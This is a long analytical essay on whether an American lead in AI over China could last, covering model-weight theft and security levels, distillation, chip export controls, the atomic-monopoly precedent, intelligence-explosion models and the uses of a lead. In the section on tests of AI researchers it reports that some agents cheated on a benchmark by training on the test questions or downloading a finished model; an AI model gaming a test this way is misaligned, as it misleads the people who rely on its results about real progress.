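Two people told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic responded that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment and cooperation with the government, while OpenAI pointed to its multiple layers of protection.

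Level 3 security is inadequate against China. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that only level 4 would stop. Such an operation costs up to $10 million, while Anthropic alone spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. Even a theft that cost $1 billion would be cheap by comparison.

Chinese companies nevertheless release models that are months behind the American ones. Either Chinese intelligence has not stolen the best weights, or it has not given them to the companies in a form they can use openly. The public evidence is not enough to tell which.

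### Does theft rule out a decisive lead?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the risk of theft to argue that a decisive strategic advantage is harder to get than advocates of racing assume. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates seem to think that, at some level, AI gives its owner decisive power over anyone even one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the gap may need to be much larger, such as level 30 against level 15.

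A state that can steal weights would then be very hard to leave behind. If it takes each new model soon after the leader finishes it, it stays perhaps one level behind and never falls 15 behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the major laboratories are unlikely to rule out such theft soon, since no fix would take them to security level 4 or 5 within a few months. They add that the thief must be skilled enough to use the model and improve it.

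China has the necessary skill. Its laboratories already train models that are a few months behind the best, so they could run and adapt a stolen one.

Compute is a bigger problem for the thief. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a state could easily afford to ask it questions. But a decisive use of AI, such as automating weapons research, would probably need a vast number of copies working at once. If China has a sixteenth of the American compute for this, as it reportedly has for training, it can run about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model. The leader would therefore keep an advantage that a comparison of the models' capabilities doesn't measure, though it may fall well short of decisive.

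The argument also assumes that theft keeps pace with progress. A spy who needs three months to steal each model is one level behind if each level takes three months to reach, and six behind if each takes two weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that rapid self-improvement could open a large gap, but argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

None of this gives me reason to expect a project with today's security to keep a lead of several years. The argument is much weaker against a project that reaches security level 5 and keeps its advantage in chips. The same argument applies to a Chinese lead, since American intelligence services could try to steal from a Chinese project.

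### What guarding a national project would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. A non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories has since drafted a standard for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) shows fairly concretely what a guarded national project would look like.

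**Sites.** The project's network would have no outside connection. Inside it, the weights would sit in "enclaves" that run only approved code, each within a single building. The buildings would follow the government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that let one person through at a time.

A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if every other defence failed. A two-terabyte file takes 23 days to leave through a link that carries one megabyte a second. At a tenth of that speed it takes 231 days, which gives the guards much longer to notice. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

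**Staff and clearances.** The draft sorts employees into five tiers by what they can access. Only employees in the top tier could enter the protected areas unescorted, and they would always have to go in pairs. Vetting for the top two tiers would include interviews with the candidates and their references. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts or new legal powers.

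AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that a standard government background check can take months or even years, and may be impossible to complete for many of the researchers a project would want, because so many come from China. The Manhattan Project vetted nearly 129,000 people, but its scientists had few other places to do that work. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

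The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Buildings take years to construct, and chips with the right protections take years to develop. The security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, don't cover physical attacks. Aschenbrenner expects a government project by 2027 or 2028, so it would probably begin with weights that a determined state could steal.

Level 5 also conflicts with the main advantage of a merger. Pooling the country's compute means linking data centres that are far apart, but the draft requires any large transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. A project might have to choose between the largest possible training run and the best-protected one.

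Better security does not itself require a merger. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme on hardware, software, personnel and facilities that would give both the government and American industry the option of level 5 security. The companies could remain competitors under such a programme.

### The cost of secrecy

Nevo told AI Frontiers that only small groups would have to follow level 5's most extreme rules, because most laboratory work doesn't need direct access to the full weights. Protecting the methods is much more disruptive than protecting the model, because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone could explain some of the most valuable ideas in AI in a single phone call.

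Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their defence on compartments, so that no single employee knows everything. At their fourth level, employees must work remotely only from approved places, report relationships and accept strict limits on foreign travel. At the fifth, remote work on the protected methods ends, staff may have to live on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This rule is especially awkward for AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas.

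Nobody has measured how much all this would slow a laboratory down. As an illustration, suppose secrecy stops all copying, which restores the 6.5 months that copying now takes off the American lead, but slows research by 20 percent. The laboratory would then lose 2.4 months of progress every year. Even if the whole benefit arrived at once, the slowdown would cancel it in less than three years, so secrecy on these terms could help over two years but would shrink the lead over ten.

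### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, the follower sends a model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require a break-in and can begin on the day the model goes on sale. But the follower learns only what its questions bring out, and it still has to train a model of its own.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). A model's developer can ban suspicious accounts, cap the number of questions and hide the model's reasoning. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation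 attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent, since the seller may be an ordinary customer.

A secret government model would be safe from distillation, at the cost of most of its economic benefit.

### Papers, people and rediscovery

Publishing a method is the easiest way to lose a lead in it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every laboratory could read the paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A follower that can read about those methods gets the savings without paying for the failed experiments. A developer that releases its model's weights gives followers the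 working model itself. American companies can study Chinese papers and open models in the same way.

The leading American laboratories have become much more secretive, which slows this route, but their researchers still change jobs and take their knowledge of what worked with them. Non-disclosure agreements and bans on joining a competitor slow the spread, but they have little effect once someone has moved to a country that won't enforce them. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. They worried most about human sources of all kinds, including staff who talk too much at conferences.

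A lead can be lost without a leak if a follower discovers the same method independently. Often the most useful thing a follower learns is that something is possible. OpenAI showed its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI suspected distillation (training on its models' outputs), but anyone who used the original could see the basic idea. Training techniques that users can't see stay exclusive longer, and some may do so for years.

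Secrecy can slow all of this, but a follower with good researchers will still find many of the methods. It then needs enough chips to use them.

### Chips: smuggled, rented and sold

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market, which the US government banned a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these, the H800.

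Smugglers get round the rules through shell companies and resellers in third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If most of those were as good as an H100, together they would have more computing power than Huawei's whole Horinger site. But smuggled chips arrive in batches, cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so it is hard to build a very large cluster from them.

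Renting is easier, because a Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia without any chip entering China. The original rules covered shipments, not the rental of computing time. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control such access. For Washington, rental has one advantage over chips already in Shenzhen, because a government with authority over the data centre can cut the customer off.

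The US government has also relaxed the controls itself. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. Under rules issued in January 2026, officials would consider licences case by case, sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and buyers had to screen their remote users. At first, the Chinese government told customs officers to keep the chips out.

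The effect on the lead depends on how many chips China receives. Doubling China's compute would shorten the American lead by roughly three months, based on the Institute for Progress's conversion between compute and months. Since the lead is only 6.5 months after accounting for copying, a generous sales policy could undo much of what a crash programme gained by pooling chips.

#### Do the controls work?

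The best evidence that export controls work is the remaining gap in compute between the United States and China, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes mostly to the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

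There is also good evidence that the controls encourage Chinese chipmaking. They gave Huawei a large home market that Nvidia would otherwise have dominated. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss. In 2023 Huawei surprised US officials with a phone whose advanced processor came from a Chinese factory, and in 2024 the Chinese government set up a semiconductor fund worth about $47 billion.

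The controls did not cause all of this. China created its first national chip fund in 2014, well before they began. Huawei also relied on more than two million AI processor dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unknowingly made for it through an intermediary, so its early output is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could do.

Both effects are probably real, but they work on different timescales. A ban on chips reduces China's compute immediately and raises demand for Chinese replacements over many years. A ban on chipmaking machines limits how quickly Chinese factories can meet that demand. The case for tight controls on both is strong if the contest ends in two or three years, but in a longer contest it depends much more on controlling the machines.

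### The atomic monopoly

The United States has tried before to keep a decisive technology to itself. Its monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks, from the first American test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949.

American predictions of how long the atomic monopoly would last varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, warned in 1944 that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. In July 1949 American intelligence gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA was still circulating the 1953 estimate on September 20, three weeks after the Soviets had tested their first bomb. Other officials were by then analysing fallout from the test, which an American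 aircraft had collected over the Pacific.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved them one or two years. Without it the monopoly would have lasted five or six years, still far short of Groves's estimate. In August 1945 the Americans also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project from which any rival could learn which general approaches had worked.

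The Soviets could not steal a supply of uranium or the reactors that turn it into plutonium, so Groves tried to buy up the world's known high-grade ore, an early form of export control. The Soviets found ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and took more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds from defeated Germany. Their first production reactor started up only in June 1948. The supply of material limited the Soviet programme's pace at least as much as knowledge did, and compute plays a similar role in AI. But Groves underestimated how hard a determined state would look for another source.

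The American nuclear monopoly achieved less than one might expect. It reassured Western Europe while the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to under two million. But it did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe or persuade Stalin to accept the American plan for international control of atomic energy. It also did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the blockade of Berlin a few months later. One reason is that the United States took years to build an arsenal after inventing the bomb. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later.

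The American lead in hydrogen bombs was even shorter. The United States exploded its first full thermonuclear device in November 1952, but the device and its refrigeration equipment weighed about 80 tonnes, and no aircraft could carry them. Nine months later the Soviets tested a smaller weapon that got part of its energy from fusion. In November 1955, three years after the Americans, they tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb. They dropped it from an aircraft, which the United States did not do with its own until six months later.

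Spies contributed much less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb than to the atomic bomb. British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, a year before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for it, and Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues appear to have reached the same idea largely by themselves. The Americans had kept the design secret fairly well, but by then the Soviet Union had its own reactors, laboratories and experienced weapons designers.

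## How a lead could grow by itself

The main reason to think a lead in AI might outlast the American nuclear monopoly is that an AI model can help build its successor, which an atomic bomb cannot do. If the leader's models do a growing share of its research, the leader improves its AI faster than a follower with weaker models, and a small lead widens on its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions this compounding as one way the United States could get powerful AI well before other countries.

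An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at every such activity could design a still better machine.

### How the loop works

A laboratory trains a model and uses copies of it to do research. The copies write code, run experiments and look for more efficient methods, such as a way to train models with fewer chips. The laboratory uses what they find to train the next model, which is better at research. If the new model also needs less computing power to run, the same chips can run more copies of it.

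The number of copies of an AI model that a company can run could matter as much as the model's skill. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit research group, told Transformer for its article *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. A company whose model matched those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

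*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same case from growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. AI adds little while its share of research is tiny, but it then quickly comes to do most of the work. For example, if AI did 1 percent as much research as humans and its output grew tenfold a year, it would match them in two years and do ten times as much in three.

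Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that the loop can also run through better chip designs or more chip factories. The software loop is the fastest because it can run on existing chips. It also suits the United States best, since it depends on good models and plentiful compute. A loop that depended on building factories would favour China, which is strong in manufacturing.

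### When progress accelerates

The loop doesn't have to produce an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the usual model, which comes from growth economics. In this model, *A* is the efficiency of the AI software (how much research it does per unit of compute), *C* is the compute available, and the AI workforce is *C* × *A*.

Two things hold it back. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. The easy ideas also go first, so each doubling of *A* divides the rate of further improvement by 2^β. With δ as a constant for how productive each researcher is,

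growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even on a fixed stock of chips. This happens when each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. Growth is exponential if the ratio *r* = λ/β is 1, faster than exponential if *r* is higher, and slower if it is lower.

Small differences in *r* have very large effects, but only after a while. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months in every case.

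| *r* | Improvement after one year | Improvement after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 times | 500 times |
| 1.0 | 8 times | 4,100 times |
| 1.2 | 9 times | 12 million times |

After one year, no benchmark could reliably tell these cases apart. After four years they differ enormously, though a real laboratory would probably hit some limit long before a 12-million-fold improvement. Ord warns that measurements near the threshold are too noisy to predict what happens next, and that good returns so far neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later.

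The published estimates don't settle the matter either. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the answer.

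#### How long each round takes

When *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity in the formula on a definite date. Ord thinks this is partly an artefact, because the formula assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice the laboratory has to train a new model first. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and researchers who run on the faster computers need only one year for the next, six months for the one after, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But Ord proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, growth never becomes infinite on a particular date, however large each improvement is.

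A minimum length for each round of improvement seems very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the best chips takes decades. Ord therefore thinks that in a plausible explosion, progress would speed up as AI shortened the rounds, continue for a while at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

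### A follower three months behind

If the follower makes the same progress as the leader but three months later, the capability gap between them depends on how quickly the leader is improving.

| Path | Leader's capability divided by follower's | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 1.7 at the start | 1.7 later | 1.7 always |
| Accelerates towards a date *T* | 1.25 a year before *T* | 4 a month before | 14 a week before |
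| Levels off at a ceiling | 1.7 far below the ceiling | 1.3 halfway up | 1.08 a year later |

On the exponential path, three months is three quarters of a doubling, and 2^0.75 is about 1.7. The gap in capability never changes.

On the accelerating path, capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date. With time in months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 3/(*T* − *t*). It starts below 1.7 because, a year before *T*, this path is still rising more slowly than the exponential one. The ratio then grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*, although the follower is never more than three months behind.

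The third path is an S-curve that also starts by doubling every four months. The leader eventually runs out of room to improve, and the follower catches up without needing any new ideas.

A constant lead in time can therefore mean a lead in capability that stays fixed, grows explosively or shrinks towards zero. We can learn little about the balance of power from an estimate that China is six months behind unless we also know which path both countries are on.

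The leader could get far ahead even without infinite growth. In Ord's example of a steady tenfold speed-up, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace. If capability used to double every four months, the leader's capability would be about 180 times its rival's.

*A* measures efficiency, so a ratio of 14 means the leader can run 14 times as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips, not that each one is 14 times as clever. Even unlimited copies might do badly at work whose results are hard to score.

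### What the laboratories have measured

By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the real gain. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a standard economic formula, their output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa prefers an estimate of around 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. But research also needs compute. With weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute,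 estimates Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, research as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

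This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a road map. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check.

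The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Perhaps Anthropic is pulling away from the others, as the theory of a widening lead predicts. METR suggests more ordinary explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

The pace of research could double without leading to an explosion. Anthropic might settle at twice its old speed, which would mean that *r* is below 1 or that something else is holding the loop back. It would take several more rounds to find out whether the pace keeps rising.

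### Tests of AI researchers

AI does best when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

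*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents the broader task of improving a raw language model's score on a particular test. Each agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The study used four small models and seven tests, ranging from competition mathematics to health advice.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the raw models and 51.1 percent for the versions finished by their developers. The raw models scored 18.1 percent when shown a few worked examples, without any training. But an agent trained Google's Gemma model to score 89 percent at using software tools, against 67 percent for Google's own version. The comparison is uneven in both directions, since the developers used far more compute but were building all-round models.

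Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. A laboratory that let such agents work unsupervised in the loop could mistake cheating for progress.

These results date from March 2026 and already understate what agents can do. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tested much newer agents on the same benchmark in November, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several methods that have raised performance since. OpenAI's internal figures also show rapid improvement. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

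Open-ended research is harder for AI agents. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing its results. The paper's authors graded the two submissions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they chose strange methods and didn't abandon dead ends.

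Anthropic's own data on models' judgement is mixed. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the human's 64 percent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

How much this weakness matters depends on how progress happens. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few humans with good judgement could direct a huge AI workforce, and the lead could widen well before AI does all the work.

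### What could hold the loop back

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that an intelligence explosion requires implausible assumptions about growth. Ideas become harder to find, and one slow step can hold up all the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think an explosion could give one state a decisive advantage, but they say Thorstad's paper may be among the strongest arguments against an explosion.

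Compute for experiments is the most obvious bottleneck. Suppose AI makes the labour in AI research 1,000 times as productive while the number of chips stays the same. With Greenblatt's weights, research speeds up about 45 times, but this result depends on clever researchers being able to largely make up for a shortage of experiments. If experiments take 45 percent of the time and can't be sped up, research speeds up at most about 2.2 times, however good the AI becomes. Much of the disagreement about an explosion is over which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

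Advocates can reply that better software also lets experiments use less compute, and that better researchers need fewer experiments. The first point holds as long as small experiments predict the results of large ones. The second depends on judgement that AI agents currently lack. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

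A shortage of compute would make an explosion less likely but could make the American lead more durable. In Ord's formula, the growth rate depends on *C*^λ, where *C* is compute. If λ is 0.5, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute improves at a quarter of the leader's pace, even with identical software. This also strengthens the case for a merger, because quadrupling the leading project's compute would double its pace at the same λ, and the benefit would compound if *r* were above 1.

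Physical industry is slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but with a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Better designs for chips or power plants also don't help until someone builds them.

### How long the leader would have

A widening lead in capability doesn't give the leader more time. A follower on the same path three months behind reaches every capability three months after the leader. But when progress is fast, the leader can do much more in those three months. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's pace of a century of technological progress in a decade, three months contain about two and a half years of progress at the ordinary rate.

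The window is longer if the follower goes through the loop more slowly. Suppose the leader needs six months of automated research to reach an important capability. A follower that starts three months later and works at a quarter of the pace needs 24 months, so it arrives 21 months after the leader. This is the advocates' best case for a lead measured in years, but a single theft of the model's weights could end that lead.

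The leader also can't use the whole window, since

usable time = follower's delay − time to recognise the capability − time to put it to use

If the delay is 6.5 months, and testing takes two months and preparation three, six weeks remain. That might be long enough for a use that needs only software, but not for one that needs a new data centre.

Even the laboratory itself may be slow to recognise that its progress is accelerating. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set an early-warning threshold of two years of progress in one year, and said in August 2026 that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. A foreign government would find the acceleration even harder to recognise. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating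 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed.

The leader would then have to decide when to act without knowing which path progress was on. If progress is accelerating towards *T*, acting a week before *T* instead of a year before raises the leader's advantage from 1.25 to 14. But if progress is about to level off, the leader loses its advantage by waiting.

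## What advantages a lead would confer

How long a leader should wait depends on what it could do with its advantage. People use "winning the AI race" to mean several outcomes. A first-mover advantage is any benefit of being first, such as customers, prestige or a head start on the next step. Military superiority means forces that would probably beat a rival's in a conventional war. The case for racing depends on the lead conferring a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state get its way against every rival.

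A state can move first without becoming superior. The Soviet Union gained a great deal of prestige by launching the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, but the United States still had far more nuclear weapons. Even a superior state may be unable to dictate terms. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. It has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it or make it give up its nuclear weapons.

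Definitions of a decisive strategic advantage differ in how long the dominance has to last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), required technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest adopt a stricter definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which a state must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Suppose a state could overpower every rival for six months before they caught up. It would meet Bostrom's definition if six months were long enough to take control, but it would meet Coates's only if it could also make its control permanent. Coates thinks a state would be unlikely to gain such an advantage even if it alone had powerful AI, because it would also have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear.

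Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a milder hope. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he suggests that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage and, optimistically, an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States as the only superpower. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) calls the idea a mirage, because a race could provoke an attack, produce an AI system that nobody controls, or destroy democracy at home.

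Even if the United States could make its 1991 dominance permanent, it would not have a decisive strategic advantage. In 1991, Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the United States could not dictate how China was governed. Aschenbrenner wants a greater advantage. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

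### From a better model to power

A better model gives a state no power until someone puts it to use, and each use needs something else in place first.

Cyber operations need the least construction. A model can start looking for software flaws as soon as it is running, but an attacker must also get into the target's network and stay there unnoticed until the right moment. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into a plant with no internet connection, but the operation took years to prepare. The damage from a cyberattack is also usually temporary, since the victim repairs its systems. Fearon thinks a one-sided lead could still greatly strengthen a state's conventional forces for a while if the state could remove every intruder from its own networks and disable the enemy's sensors and communications. If both sides had such tools, neither could be sure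 its own weapons would work, which might make both more cautious.

Intelligence analysis is probably the quickest route to a large military gain. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A better model could work through this backlog without any new sensors. Using it would require secure computers, access to secret data and commanders willing to act on its findings, which might take months rather than years to arrange. Planning would also improve, although no AI could predict where a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

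New weapons take much longer because they need prototypes, tests, factories and trained crews. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Drones are quicker to build, and using them early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's. But a government would still have to settle thousands of disputes over contracts, jobs and designs, and those who lose out may not accept even a clever plan.

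Industrial growth needs factories, power plants and machines, so it changes the balance between large countries slowly. Suppose two economies start the same size, and AI lets one grow by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. The first is twice as large after three years and 15 times as large after almost 12. The United States already has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's, and it still can't make Russia give way on the matters Russia cares about most.

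Influence campaigns can begin almost at once, since most of the audience is already online. Getting a foreign public or government to do something specific is much harder. Fearon expects better propaganda mainly to increase distrust and division, as social media has done. That could weaken a rival, but small groups could run such campaigns too, and they would also target the leading country's public.

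### How fast institutions adopt AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of their effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of drug development, where AI may well speed up discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Nuclear forces are about as safety-critical as any field, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

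Businesses have also been slow to benefit. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, only 37 percent said AI was contributing to their organisation's operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. Many firms had added AI tools without redesigning the work around them.

Advocates of racing reply that capable AI would shorten the delay. It could test designs in simulation, write training manuals and complete regulatory paperwork. Defence contractors now wait for each new engineer's security clearance, whereas an AI system would need clearance only once, and the contractor could then run thousands of copies. A frightened government can also move quickly. In 2020 Britain approved the first Covid-19 vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they want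 to find out how far drug testing could be sped up.

But the reply applies better to some kinds of work than to others. Imagine a ten-year weapons programme with six years of design, software and documentation and four years of construction, physical tests and training. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the programme takes 4.6 years, and even if AI does it instantly, the programme takes four. An American lead of 6.5 months would end long before then, as would the 21-month lead that compounding research might produce. To use a lead that short, a government would have to rely mostly on software and on equipment it already owned, unless AI also greatly sped up construction and testing.

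### The problem of nuclear retaliation

A decisive advantage would be hardest to gain over a rival with nuclear weapons. A rival with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, can destroy some of its enemy's cities even after losing on the battlefield.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a much stronger opponent. North Korea's leader, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. An AI lead that left a rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons would therefore help least in disputes over what that rival cares about most.

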